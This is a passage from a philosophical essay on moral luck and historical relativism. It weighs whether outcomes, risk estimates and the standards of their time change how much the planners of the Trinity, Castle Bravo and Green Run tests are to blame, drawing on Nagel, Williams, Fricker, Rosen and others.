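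Zimmerman excludes almost all luck from judgments of blame but still holds people responsible. In his example, George shoots Henry over an insult. Georg would freely have shot Henrik for the same reason, but he is deaf and never hears Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as blameworthy as George, even though Georg is responsible for nothing. By this reasoning, every officer who would have fired Bravo in those winds, had he been in command, is as much to blame as the men who did. This view is consistent but hard to believe. There may be no fact about what each of those officers would freely have done. Nathan Hanna offers the counterexample of Jenny, who has lived her whole life in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits that help people resist tyranny. She would have collaborated in a place like Nazi Germany, but she seems to Hanna less culpable than someone who actually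 did.

Demirtas (2025), in *Drawing a Line*, defends what he calls the most popular position, which rejects luck in results and accepts the other kinds. He argues that the other kinds can affect what makes a person morally responsible, while the results of an action cannot. On this account, a posting to Bikini matters because it gives an officer a decision for which he may deserve blame. The fallout that follows does not increase that blame.

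A critic will say this assumes what it needs to prove, since people who believe in resultant luck think causing harm is part of what makes a person blameworthy. Demirtas (2023), in an earlier dissertation, *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, gives two arguments that might help. One is that if a woman throws a rock at somebody and loses consciousness before it lands, her degree of blame is already fixed, so it would be odd if the landing were part of what makes her blameworthy. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the degree stays open until the rock lands.

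The other argument is better. In it, a force field protects a man so well that killing him takes, say, 1,000 bullets. A thousand assassins, each unaware of the others, fire one bullet each, and he dies. Michael Moore, who believes that outcomes count, has estimated that attempted murder deserves about half the blame of murder. If blame also rises with causal contribution, each assassin gets 50.05% of the blame that a lone killer would get, although each freely and knowingly set out to kill a man and helped to do it. This is a serious problem for anyone who ties blame to the size of a contribution, but less so for someone who says that any contribution to a death brings the full blame. Demirtas calls that reply ad hoc, which seems a little hasty.

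So the position is coherent, but it conflicts with the Control Principle. If a posting that an officer did not control can determine whether the officer deserves blame, the principle is false as stated, and the numbered argument loses its first premise. People who follow Demirtas must argue from what makes someone blameworthy, as he and Talbert do. They can no longer object that it is unfair to blame the unlucky director for the wind, because it is just as unfair that one officer faces a terrible decision and another does not.

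Philip Swenson has tried to remove that unfairness. Suppose a woman who finds a drowning child has a 90% chance of rescuing him and earning 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance of failing and earning 90 units of blame. She can expect to deserve (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 90) = 0, the same as someone who walks along the river and meets nobody. The example works, but Swenson chose numbers that come out at zero, and there is no obvious reason why the real ones would.

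### Risks that hurt nobody

Ignoring outcomes spares people extra blame for bad luck, but it also denies them credit for good luck. Reassuring results are hindsight too, so the low estimate of deaths from the Green Run cannot excuse its planners, who did not have it in 1949. To defend the release, they would need a reason, based on what they knew that night, that they could have given to the families living around Hanford.

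An action may also seem to have hurt nobody only because the harm could not be detected. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) rejects the idea that effects too small to detect are of no concern. He imagines exposing 1,000 people to a substance that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. That is five extra cancers, but no survey could distinguish them from random variation. A substance that gave five of the 1,000 a liver cancer almost unknown in other people would do the same amount of harm, but the victims would be easy to identify.

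At Trinity, the feared disaster was impossible, so a judgment by results has nothing to say about the decision to risk it. The evidence that Arthur Compton ever set a limit of three in a million is thin, but the figure is useful for working out what accepting such a risk would mean. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the expected number of deaths was

(3 ÷ 1,000,000) × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

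This is an average over many imaginary repetitions of the test. In nearly all of them the atmosphere does not ignite, and in three out of every million everybody dies.

The war is the most obvious justification for accepting 6,900 expected deaths. In July 1945 far more people than that were still dying in it every month, so a bomb that ended it even a few weeks earlier would save more than 6,900 lives. But nobody knew in July how much difference the bomb would make. Germany, whose possible bomb had been the original reason for the project, had surrendered in May.

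The sum also leaves out everyone born later. If another hundred billion people would otherwise have lived, the expected loss rises by 300,000 lives. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when people never come to exist, but anyone who thinks it is will find it very hard to justify the limit by pointing to the war.

Each person's share of the risk was a three-in-a-million chance of death. People often accept risks of that size for minor conveniences, but usually by choice and for their own benefit. A farmer in a neutral country had no say in the Trinity test and much less to gain from it than an American soldier waiting to invade Japan.

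Finally, the calculation might have been wrong. Hansson points out that, for non-experts, the possibility of expert error may be the largest part of a risk. Suppose an outsider thought there was one chance in a thousand that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and one chance in a hundred of ignition if they had. That alone gives a ten in a million chance of ignition, or 23,000 expected deaths.

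On this view, the discovery that ignition was physically impossible does not change how Compton should be judged. If he really would have gone ahead at a three-in-a-million risk, his willingness to do so is open to the same criticism as if the atmosphere had caught fire. Hans Bethe is in a different position because, by his own account, he had studied the reaction and found it incredibly unlikely. He and Compton may have accepted very different risks in approving of the same test.

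### Which probability counts

Judging people by "the risk" is a problem because the risk they believed they were taking, the risk the evidence supported and the risk a proper inquiry would have found can all differ.

Judging people by the risk they believed they were taking fits most naturally with the idea that blame depends on a person's state of mind. Demirtas argues that blame requires neither knowledge nor even a true belief. In an example he takes from Gideon Rosen, a man called Dorfman poisons his wife's tea with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. Dorfman had no good grounds for thinking it would kill her, but he is clearly to blame. Demirtas also thinks that someone who searches hard for the right course and gets it wrong deserves praise, because they did exactly what we encourage people to do.

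Judging people by their beliefs alone seems to reward self-deception. Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed that his ship was sound, but Clifford wrote that he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Someone who thinks only the believed risk counts can still blame the owner for the earlier benighting act of stifling his doubts. But that defense does not cover someone who was too incurious to have doubts in the first place.

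Judging people by what an inquiry would have found solves that problem, but it brings back the luck that the ex ante view was supposed to exclude. Two designers might skip the same check for the same reason, when the check would have found nothing in one case and a fatal error in the other. By the standard of discoverable risk, only the second designer ran a serious risk, though neither had any idea what the check would show.

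For the designers of Castle Bravo, the choice between these probabilities makes a great difference:

- By the believed risk, they planned a bomb of about 6 megatons in good faith, and the extra yield is no mark against them.
- By the supported risk, the verdict depends on whether the evidence includes measurements of lithium-7 that the designers could have looked up but had not put together. If it does, the yield forecast was badly out of line with it.
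- By the discoverable risk, they look plainly at fault, since the estimate that Los Alamos made that July shows roughly what a proper check would have found.

The verdict on the commanders changes less. They had reason to trust the yield they were given, and if they sincerely thought that Rongelap was in little danger, the risk they believed they were taking counts in their favour. But what they knew about the winds gave them little reason for confidence, and a proper inquiry into the yield would have made the danger look worse.

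It seems best to use different probabilities for different questions. Whether the test was wrong depends on the risk that the evidence supported, because that is what the planners would have had to justify to the people downwind. How much the planners are to blame depends on what they believed and on each earlier decision not to look further. What an inquiry would have found matters only if they had reason to make one. An example from Hansson shows how this reason grows with the stakes. He checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows that it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because a mistake would now kill him, even though the evidence about the gun is the same as before.

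People lived downwind of Bikini, so the designers had a strong reason to check any assumption that could greatly change the yield. If one of them noticed that the forecast relied on an untested assumption that lithium-7 would add nothing to the yield, and left it unchecked, that was close to recklessness. If none of them noticed, they deserve less blame, even though the bomb and the fallout were the same. The commanders cannot say that they failed to notice the winds, because the winds were in their weather briefing.

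## The view that outcomes change how much people are to blame

People who blame the commanders of the Castle Bravo nuclear test usually consider both the weather briefing before the test and the burns on Rongelap. Philosophers who accept resultant luck think the burns should count. On this view, the commanders took a bad risk and injured people by taking it, so they deserve more blame than if all the fallout had landed on empty sea. Surveys can show how many people agree, but a popular judgment can be mistaken, so the view needs arguments.

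### What is left if luck does not count

The best-known argument lies behind Nagel's remark that the area left for moral judgment shrinks to a point. The unlucky director did not control the wind, so we set aside the fifty injuries and judge only his decision to fire. But he faced that decision only because somebody posted him to this site, and he did not control that either. So we judge instead what he would have decided in one post or another. That depends on how cautious he is, which comes largely from his genes and upbringing. If we set his temperament aside too and judge only a bare effort of will, that effort also has causes that go back to before he was born, so nothing is left to judge.

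Judging people only by their decisions does not fully exclude luck, because luck can affect decisions directly. Nagel borrows an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who pointed out that a coughing fit can interfere with a man's decision as easily as with his aim.

Nagel thought it too quick to conclude that a principle with such consequences must be false. He argued that each time we notice a new way in which people lacked control, the lack of control itself makes us less willing to blame them, so we are doing more than following a bad generalisation to an absurd conclusion. He also considered holding people responsible for what they actually did, even when luck played a part. His only objection was that this doesn't explain why we come to doubt that they are to blame, which someone who wants to keep blaming people can probably accept.

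The argument has a gap, though. It shows that nobody can exclude all luck and still blame people, but one could exclude only luck in results, as Demirtas does. The usual reason for stopping there is fairness, and Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, uses five people to show why he finds that unstable:

- The first drives home drunk, mounts the kerb and kills a pedestrian.
- The second drives in exactly the same way, but nobody is standing there.
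- The third gets into her car drunk and it won't start.
- The fourth would have done the same as the others, but had to work that night and missed the party.
- The fifth lost her father to a drunk driver as a child, and because of that would never drive drunk.

None of them chose what separates her from the others. If it is unfair to blame the first more than the second, it is just as unfair to blame the second more than the last three. Hartman argues that complete fairness of this kind would require people to have created themselves from nothing. Anyone who blames drunk drivers at all has therefore accepted blame that is unfair in this sense, and cannot use unfairness as an objection only to luck in results.

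Hartman's argument about fairness seems right, but it only removes an objection to resultant luck. Someone can accept all of it and still reject resultant luck for a different reason, such as Talbert's view that only disregard for other people makes resentment fitting.

### Why harm might add to blame

Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, tries to supply the missing reason. On this account,

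blame deserved = (degree of responsibility) × (wrongfulness of what the person did)

Responsibility runs from 0, for someone with a complete excuse, to 1. A teenager and an adult who commit the same crime may differ in responsibility. A murderer and a petty thief differ in the wrongfulness of what they did, even if they had equal control over it. Tiffany counts harm as part of wrongfulness, because killing somebody is worse than shooting at them and missing.

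Tiffany warns against expecting precision, but invented numbers can illustrate the account. Suppose that exposing the town to an unjustified risk has a wrongfulness of 10 and that injuring fifty people adds 30. If both directors are fully responsible, the lucky one deserves 10 units of blame and the unlucky one 40. If pressure from above halves their responsibility, they deserve 5 and 20. If a superior deceived them with convincing false figures, and this excuses them completely, both deserve 0 however many people fell ill, because on this account a bad outcome adds blame only when the person is already at fault.

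Nagel had suggested something similar, that ordinary blame seems to depend on the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would give a score of zero to every director who was lucky enough to cause no harm, so the risk has to be counted separately, as it is in the example.

A critic will ask how the wind can make an act more wrong if it cannot make the person more responsible. Part of the answer is that, in the looser everyday sense of "control", people can control something without controlling every condition it depends on. Otherwise they would control hardly anything. Carlson, Johansson and Nyman, in *Higher-Order Control*, find it plausible that an assassin controls whether she commits murder, even though she does not control whether a bird gets in the way of the bullet. In this sense the unlucky director did control the injuries, since nobody would have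 fallen ill if he had called off the test.

The lucky director had the same power, however, so the critic can still insist that the two deserve the same judgment. Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, denies that this follows from the Control Principle. The principle limits what we may judge each person for. Hanna thinks the claim that people who differ only by luck must be judged equally is a separate one, and he rejects it. If he is right, the argument for judging both directors ex ante fails at its second step.

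Blaming people more for worse outcomes need not be a mistake of hindsight. Nagel gives the example of a parent who has left the bath running with the baby in it. As he runs upstairs, the parent already knows that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if it hasn't. A director can likewise work out both verdicts before firing. So a panel that blames the unlucky director more need not have changed its estimate of the risk.

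### Careless people and killers

Özbe (2026) argues in *Moral Luck, Blameworthiness and mens rea* that a driver who texts at the wheel and hits nobody deserves less blame than one who texts and hits a pedestrian, but that an assassin who shoots and misses is no less to blame than one who hits. (*Mens rea* is the legal term for a guilty state of mind.) Much of this debate treats the driver who hits nobody and the assassin who misses as having the same kind of luck. By texting, both drivers ran what Özbe calls a moral risk, the risk of becoming more blameworthy if they hurt someone. The driver who hit nobody neither intended harm nor caused any. The assassin who missed was not lucky in the everyday sense, because she was trying to hit.

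Özbe proposes a scale on which good luck reduces blame most for negligent people, less for reckless ones, and less still as they come closer to intending harm. This matters for experimenters because they rarely want to hurt anybody. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted a working bomb, and even the planners of the Green Run, who released iodine on purpose, did not do it to make people ill. If Özbe is right, outcomes affect how much most people who test dangerous technology are to blame, and the assassin cases common in this literature are a poor guide to judging them. Demirtas's case of the thousand assassins, for example, is a much weaker objection to the view that outcomes affect blame only for people who did not intend harm.

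The scale is in some tension with the argument for it. The idea of a moral risk fits best when people know that they are gambling. The two directors knew about the 1%, so it seems fair to tell the unlucky one that he knowingly took the risk. A designer who never noticed the assumption about lithium-7 ran the same kind of moral risk without knowing it, yet on Özbe's scale luck should make more difference to the designer than to the director. On the same scale, a steady wind helps a director who never checked the weather more than it helps one who checked and gambled. That is acceptable only if we also blame the first director for not checking.

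### Choices that only success can justify

Bernard Williams went further and argued that some choices are neither justified nor unjustified until the result is known. He imagined a painter named Gauguin, loosely based on the real one, who leaves his family to become a real painter, though he cares about them and knows what leaving will do to them. Nobody can know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams held that only success could justify the choice, and that if Gauguin fails, he will have no basis for thinking he was justified.

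Williams doubted that any moral rule could settle the matter in advance. A rule that lets great artists leave their families is useless to a man who does not yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would reward self-delusion. If the rule requires a reasonable conviction, Williams asked, should Gauguin "consult professors of art"? No professor could have told him whether he would be a great artist. A test director can consult physicists, who can often say quite a lot about what a device will do. The less an inquiry could have revealed, the closer the director's situation is to Gauguin's.

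Only an internal failure, turning out not to be a good enough painter, would show that Gauguin was wrong to go to Tahiti. If an injury on the way stopped him painting, luck external to the project would have ended it, and he would never know whether he was right to go. Internal luck can also depend on other people. In Williams's other example, Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for her lover Vronsky. Her project fails from within when the relationship breaks down under the demands placed on it, even though the relationship depends on Vronsky as well as on her. If Vronsky had died in an accident, the failure would have been external.

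For a test director, a fault in the device is an internal failure, while a flood that destroys the site the week before the test is an external one. Whether a change of wind is internal or external depends on how the project is described. If the aim is only to find out whether the device works, the wind is external. If the aim is also to avoid hurting anybody, the director's job includes choosing a day when the wind will hold, so a change of wind counts against the director. Castle Bravo succeeded by the first description, since the bomb worked, but the people of Rongelap had no reason to accept that description.

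Williams admitted that even a successful Gauguin may be unable to justify himself to the people he hurt. Nagel replied that success then determines only how Gauguin feels about his own life, and those feelings need not be moral ones. For the verdict to be moral, Gauguin would have to have been able to say truthfully, before he left, that he would be justified if he became a great painter and not otherwise. Nagel's objection seems decisive for judging test directors. A director's pride in a successful career does not explain to the town why he was entitled to put it at risk.

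### Agent-regret

Williams also contributed the idea of agent-regret, which the faultless lorry driver in his example feels. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that the accident was not his fault, but they would think something was wrong with him if he agreed too quickly.

The unlucky director is in the same position if his test was the only way to protect the city from the devices stored beside it. A visiting physicist who watched the test will be sorry about the fifty people in hospital. The director will also think that he did this to them, and he may want to go to the hospital himself. Williams offered a way to tell apart two attitudes the director might have, which is to ask how he would react to learning that insurance bought by somebody else had already compensated the victims. If the news would settle his unease, he sees the injuries as a cost that it was fair to charge to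 him. If he would still feel that he should do something, he has agent-regret.

Nagel does not count such cases as moral bad luck, because there was no fault for the outcome to make worse. Agent-regret therefore does not directly support the claim that outcomes change blame. It does suggest that causing an injury changes a person's relation to the victims even when nobody is to blame.

### Control over whether one has control

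Carlson and colleagues give a newer argument for moral luck that compares two people who do much the same things with equally bad results. In their example, Celia can copy one person's mental states into another. She flips a coin to choose between Alf and Bo. When it lands heads, she begins overwriting Bo's mind with Alf's, moment by moment. Alf goes on to do several bad things, and Bo does much the same. Alf seems to blame for what he does, while Bo seems blameless, or nearly so, because Celia has taken away her control.

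People who reject moral luck tie blame to control, so they should readily agree that Alf is more to blame than Bo. But the coin decided which of the two kept control. Alf had first-order control, which is control over his actions, and Bo did not. Neither had second-order control, which is control over whether they have first-order control. How much blame each deserves therefore depends on something neither of them controlled. The objection that moral luck is unfair also fails here, because it would be unfair to blame Bo as much as Alf. A critic could insist that Alf is blameless too, since he lacked second-order control. Carlson and colleagues reply that such a critic would also have to require third-order control, fourth-order control and so on, which nobody has.

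In *Moral luck and higher-order control* (2026), Huete Rodríguez replies that this is not moral luck. The reply argues that such a complete intervention would suppress Bo's identity, so judging her for what her body does would make as little sense as judging a stranger. On this reading, we do not find Bo less blameworthy than Alf, because we do not judge her. Carlson and colleagues had already considered a similar objection. In their second case, the manipulator, Cecil, interferes with only some of Bo's decisions, so she clearly remains a person whom others can judge. Huete Rodríguez could say that those decisions are not Bo's. That is plausible, but a coin toss still determined which of the two, Bo or Alf, could be blamed for anything.

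So the argument probably does establish some kind of moral luck, though it has less bearing on the two directors. The coin took away Bo's control over her actions, but the wind didn't affect either director's control over whether to fire. Someone can accept that luck determines who gets to make a blameworthy choice and still deny that the result adds to the blame. Carlson and colleagues leave open which kind of luck they have found. They call the case an indirect challenge to people who reject resultant luck, who must now identify a relevant difference. The difference in control seems a reasonable candidate. Nyman adds in *Moral Principles* that nobody controls the principles that make people blameworthy, although these clearly affect what people are responsible for. That is true, but the same principles apply to both directors, so they cannot explain why one would deserve more blame.

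### Scientists who expect to be judged

The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum thinks moral luck is real and asks how scientists should live with it. Research has consequences that nobody can foresee, and these change how people judge the researcher. If the consequences are bad, the researcher looks thoughtless. Scientists who fear this may change their topic or hold back results to protect their future reputation.

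Grinbaum refers to a dispute over bird flu. Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and in January 2012 they and other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such work. Luck could affect their reputations whatever they did. The pause would have looked feeble if an altered virus had later escaped, and like a serious mistake if a natural pandemic had started in the meantime.

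He also cites the 2019 release of GPT-2, a text-generating program made by the AI company OpenAI. Santa Clara University's *Open Source AI* quotes the company as saying that it first published only a much smaller version because people might use the full one to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI switched to a staged release, publishing larger versions one after another, and by August it had reached half the full size. Staging leaves less to luck because developers can see what people do with one version before they release the next. But it works only while nobody else can build the same thing, and that August other researchers announced that they had replicated GPT-2.

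Grinbaum advises scientists to try wholeheartedly, which means giving the work their full attention and caring more about trying than about succeeding. If the results are harmful, he writes, the public will still hold them responsible, "and rightly so". He also concedes that outsiders cannot measure wholeheartedness. In a legend he retells, the prophet Jeremiah is so absorbed in building a golem, an artificial man, that the golem has to point out that people will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the man they meet in the street. The designers of Castle Bravo may have been just as absorbed when they failed to account for lithium-7. Wholeheartedness may help a scientist to keep working, but it is a weak defence if the work causes harm.

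Sand and Copeland (2020), in *Luck as a challenge for the responsible governance of science and technology*, read Grinbaum as proposing that scientists be judged by whether they assess the consequences as thoroughly as they can. That standard could be more useful to a committee, though it is close to the ex ante view.

Sand and Copeland write about "responsible research and innovation", a movement that asks scientists and funders to anticipate the effects of new technology and respond to public values. They describe it as an attempt to contain luck, and think it cannot fully succeed. One obstacle is a dilemma that David Collingridge described around 1980. Nobody can know a technology's real effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is too entrenched to control. Another obstacle is that luck can be good. Alexander Fleming was not looking for penicillin when he found it, and a system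 that prevented every surprise would lose such discoveries.

They also observe that people who attribute an accident to luck tend to stop looking for anyone to hold accountable. That is reasonable when a loose roof tile hits a passer-by, but it would be a mistake at Bikini, where the wind was a matter of luck but the commanders decided how much would depend on it.

### The gambler who wins

Neither founder of the debate thought that winning excuses everything, although counting outcomes may seem too lenient on somebody who gambles with other people's lives and wins. Nagel wrote that some things are so risky that "no results can make them all right". Williams gave the example of a trustee who manages money for children. The trustee may not gamble with it even if the children would get all the winnings, and winning does not remove the objection. A director who could gamble with the lives of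 a town is in much the same position.

On this view, how much blame a lucky risk-taker deserves depends on how much the risk deserves by itself. In the invented figures above, the lucky director deserved 10 units and the unlucky one 40, but the first number could just as well be 35. In practice people tend to set it low. Nagel noted that a drunk driver who hits nobody will face much milder reproach than one who hits someone. If committees treated directors like that, about 99 in every 100 who took an unjustified 1% risk would face little blame, and they would have little reason to stop.

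For the largest risks, outcomes cannot change how much blame people receive. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to blame Oppenheimer or Compton, so people could only ever have blamed them for taking the risk. A defender of resultant luck can accept this, but then has to agree with the ex ante view about the cases where the most is at stake.

### Blame and what a person owes

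The claim that outcomes change what a person owes is weaker than the claim that they change blame, though the two are easily confused. The unlucky director owes fifty people an explanation, help with their treatment, and probably an apology, while the lucky director has no injured people to help. Even Zimmerman, who lets results affect only the scope of responsibility, can accept the weaker claim, and the law sometimes requires payment from people who were not at fault.

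Carlson and colleagues list ways philosophers have tried to explain away the feeling that the unlucky deserve more blame. One is that we mistake a heavier obligation for heavier blame. If the unlucky director has paid for everything and apologised, and all fifty people have recovered, some of the urge to blame him more than his colleague seems to go away. He would still seem callous if he felt no worse than the lucky director, but agent-regret is enough to explain that. So the weaker claim accounts for much of what makes resultant luck attractive. Özbe's argument about people who knowingly took a moral risk gives the best support for what remains, and it is plausible but hardly conclusive.

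People who accept the stronger claim need not blame the unlucky as much as they deserve. Hartman argues in *Moral Luck and the Imperfect Duty to Spare Blame* that luck can increase the blame a person deserves and also, at least sometimes, help create a duty to withhold some of it. An officer reviewing Castle Bravo who knew that he would have given the same order would have had good reason to blame the commanders less than they deserved. But the people of Rongelap needed treatment whoever had been in command, so he would have had no reason to reduce what they were owed.

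## Whether people can be judged only by the standards of their time

When defenders of past decisions say that we should not judge people by today's standards, they often have in mind that others with the same training might have decided the same way. An officer reviewing Castle Bravo, for example, might have given the same order as its commanders because he had learned his job in the same years and from the same people. Defenders can mean three things: that the act was right because people accepted it at the time, that it was wrong but whoever did it has an excuse, or that there is no point in judging people so distant from us. The difference matters to the families who lived around Hanford in 1949, when the government released iodine over their farms in the Green Run without telling them. If acceptance at the time made the release right, nobody wronged them. If it was wrong but excusable,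 somebody did, and the government may owe them something even if no individual deserves blame.

### Right because people accepted it

Relativism starts from the idea that morality comes at least partly from a shared way of life, and *Styles of Moral Relativism* notes that ways of life differ markedly between cultures. A popular version contradicts itself, as Bernard Williams pointed out in an argument that Fricker (2010) recounts in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams’ Relativism of Distance*. Its supporters say that "right" only means "right for a given society" and conclude that it is wrong to judge other societies, but they intend that "wrong" to hold for everybody. A more careful relativist says only that each society's practices are right for that society.

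The view that people can be judged only by the standards of their time has some merit. Rudy-Hiller (2019) argues in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency* that nobody can act on an abstract principle, such as avoiding unjustifiable harm, until a community has worked out what it means in practice. For instance, what counts as fair warning of a danger surely depends in part on what people expect. But Rudy-Hiller adds that this is compatible with a single true morality, and a community can interpret a good principle badly. If acceptance alone made acts right, anyone who criticised an accepted practice of their own society would be mistaken by definition.

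The claim also fits secret tests badly. The families around Hanford could not accept the Green Run, because they had never heard of the release. Only its planners accepted it. By then the Atomic Energy Commission's own working group on stack gases was calling for emissions as close to zero as possible, so the Green Run was open to criticism even by the official standards of 1949.

### Too distant to judge

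Williams himself defended a view he called the relativism of distance. He asked how it would affect anyone's thinking to imagine oneself as "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of its injustices. On his account, we are in real confrontation with another moral outlook if a group of us could adopt it, live by it in our actual circumstances and keep our hold on reality. Otherwise the confrontation is notional, and words like "right" and "wrong" are out of place. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Williams thought we need not judge the samurai's code, but he did not claim that it was right for the samurai. He made an exception for justice, partly because we can call a society unjust without asking who was to blame.

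Fricker objects that this test rules out too much. Hardly anyone today could sincerely live by Victorian attitudes to women or class, yet Williams thought we could judge the Victorians. Many living cultures would also fail the test, and he thought we could judge all of them. She also asks why our ability to adopt an outlook should determine whether we may appraise it. Gray (2024) replies in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment* that interpreting Williams's term "outlook" differently can meet her criticisms.

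Fricker's second objection seems hard to answer, but judgments of the nuclear tests don't depend on who is right, because the Atomic Energy Commission isn't distant enough from us to be exempt from judgment, as a samurai might be. Gray takes Williams to allow moral assessment of the recent past, and the tests are recent enough that Hans Bethe was still giving interviews about Trinity in 1991. The planners also defended what they did by appeal to national defence and public safety, which officials still cite.

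### Wrong but excused

Fricker thinks Williams's view is right only about blame. She imagines a schoolmaster a few decades ago who regularly canes boys. He takes no pleasure in it and does not deceive himself. Like nearly everyone around him, he thinks it is a proper part of discipline. Fricker says that he did wrong, since he assaulted children, but that we should not blame him, because he was not in a historical position to see it that way. She holds that blame is inappropriate when an act is due to a "structurally caused inability to form the requisite moral thought".

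"Structurally" means that the cause lies in the culture or period. A present-day schoolmaster who canes boys because he was beaten as a child, while everyone around him can see that it is wrong, can still be blamed. So can a schoolmaster in the past who had come to see caning as brutal but carried on, although the risk of losing his job might reduce his blame to almost nothing. Everyone else is judged by the routine moral thinking of their day. Henry VIII can be blamed even by that standard, since many Tudors could see that it was wrong to kill a wife for disappointing him. Courts deal with a related question when a company argues in its defence that it followed the custom of its industry.

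Fricker proposes a milder judgment, which she calls moral-epistemic disappointment, for people who were slow to take up a new moral idea that was already spreading. The schoolmaster might feel this disappointment in himself after he retires.

By this standard the commanders of Bravo have little excuse for leaving people on Rongelap. The navy had moved islanders for the 1946 tests, so the idea that they should not be in the path of fallout was routine. The idea that ranchers in New Mexico were entitled to know about a secret weapons test nearby may have been much less routine in 1945. If so, Fricker's view would allow us to be disappointed in the Trinity planners for not warning them, but perhaps not to blame them.

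### Rosen's argument

Gideon Rosen would excuse many more people. His argument runs as follows:

1. People who do wrong in ignorance are to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. This holds for moral ignorance as well as for factual ignorance.
3. People cannot simply choose what to believe. So they are to blame for their ignorance only if they are to blame for something they did, or failed to do, that led to it, such as not asking an obvious question.
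4. They did that earlier thing either knowing that they should not or in ignorance. If they did it in ignorance, step 1 applies again, and we have to look further back.
5. So blame must always trace back to a moment when a person acted against their own judgment about what they had most reason to do. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia.
6. We can never be confident in a particular case that there was such a moment.
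7. So we should suspend judgment about whether anyone is to blame.

Rosen's example of moral ignorance is an ancient slaveholder whose slaves were captured in war. Everyone agrees that slavery is a terrible fate, but nobody has ever suggested to the slaveholder that keeping slaves is wrong. Rosen concludes that he is not to blame, since he has not ignored any arguments against slavery.

Step 6 is based on the claim that minds are opaque, including one's own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* quotes Rosen's comparison between the akratic person, who acts while still believing that the act is a mistake, and the ordinary weak-willed person, who loses confidence at the time and decides that the alternative is just as reasonable. The two look the same from outside. Zimmerman and Neil Levy accept much of the argument but conclude instead that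 clear-eyed akrasia is rare.

Step 5 excuses more people than it may seem to. An officer might know that a secret release wrongs the people nearby but believe that national security gives him a stronger reason to go ahead. He is doing what he thinks he has most reason to do, so Rosen would count him as ignorant too.

FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, rejects step 6, the claim that we can never tell whether someone knew better. He often knows that he should not be eating another bowl of ice cream while he is eating it. People feel guilty while doing things, and some later admit that they knew better. This seems enough to defeat step 6. But the first five steps are unaffected, and they still imply that nobody is to blame for a wrong that traces back only to moral ignorance.

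### Choosing not to know

Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that supposed cultural blindness is often affected ignorance, in which people choose not to know what they could easily have found out. Free Greeks lived off slavery, so they had a motive not to examine whether it was wrong. She also denied that blame can be shifted from individuals to their culture, because a culture survives only through what individuals choose to do.

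Rosen can agree that people who deliberately avoided the truth are to blame, since they knew that avoiding it was wrong. If self-interest shaped people's beliefs without their noticing, he would say that the beliefs merely happened to them and they are not to blame. That reply is less convincing, because we blame people for convenient beliefs, as Clifford blamed the shipowner in his example.

Moody-Adams's diagnosis does not fit every case. Benson points out in *Culture and Responsibility* that Aristotle considered objections to slavery and tried to assess the practice, but still got it wrong. Benson then imagines a Greek slave who was brought up to regard himself as another man's equipment and largely accepts slavery. It would be absurd to say that he chose not to know. Benson thinks the important question is what knowledge we can fairly expect of people in their position, which may be less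 than they could conceivably have worked out.

### Avoidable vices

FitzPatrick asks much the same question about Mr. Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter sincerely thinks he treats poor families acceptably. He never chose to stay ignorant, but he dismisses every objection out of arrogance and laziness. Nothing about his abilities or his town prevented him from doing better. FitzPatrick concludes that ignorance is culpable if a person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and failed to because of such vices, even if the person never acted against their own better judgment (akrasia).

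Rosen would answer that an arrogant man believes his critics are not worth hearing. Nobody has time to consider every objection, so Potter is managing his opinions sensibly by his own standards, and under step 4 we have to look further back. FitzPatrick responds that Potter knows better from his work, where he would never rely on a market forecast from a single firm with an interest in the answer. Yet he takes his moral views from people who profit from them.

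This response applies especially strongly to scientists and engineers, because checking assumptions is their job. A physicist who would insist on a second calculation of a bomb's yield has little excuse for asking only the bomb's sponsors whether it is acceptable to put people nearby at risk. FitzPatrick admits that the approach has limits. He would withhold blame where a culture put the relevant knowledge out of reach, but he has no general way to identify those cases.

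### Whether false moral belief excuses at all

In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) thinks FitzPatrick makes moral knowledge sound too easy, because many people reflect carefully, listen to their critics and still reach terrible conclusions. She describes a businessman who worries when his brother calls him ruthless, discusses it with him at length, and decides that maximising profit is better for the economy overall, although economic progress will always hurt some people. Harman holds that he is still to blame, because false moral beliefs do not excuse people, even those who formed them carefully.

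Harman's argument depends on why factual ignorance excuses. A woman who puts cyanide in someone's coffee, thinking it's sugar, has nothing in her mind that could be a basis for blame. But the slaveholder knows that he is enslaving a human being. Harman suggests that, whatever he believes about right and wrong, he is blameworthy because he cares too little about things that matter morally, such as other people's suffering.

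Rosen would reply that the slaveholder has done everything anyone could ask of him, and that it is unfair to demand that he see the significance of the facts when nobody had ever pointed it out. Rudy-Hiller's example of sexual harassment lends this reply some support. Before feminists coined the term, men and women could see what was happening at work, but many could not recognise it as a serious wrong. Rudy-Hiller thinks some harassers may still have had a fair opportunity to know better, but that knowing the facts did not guarantee them one.

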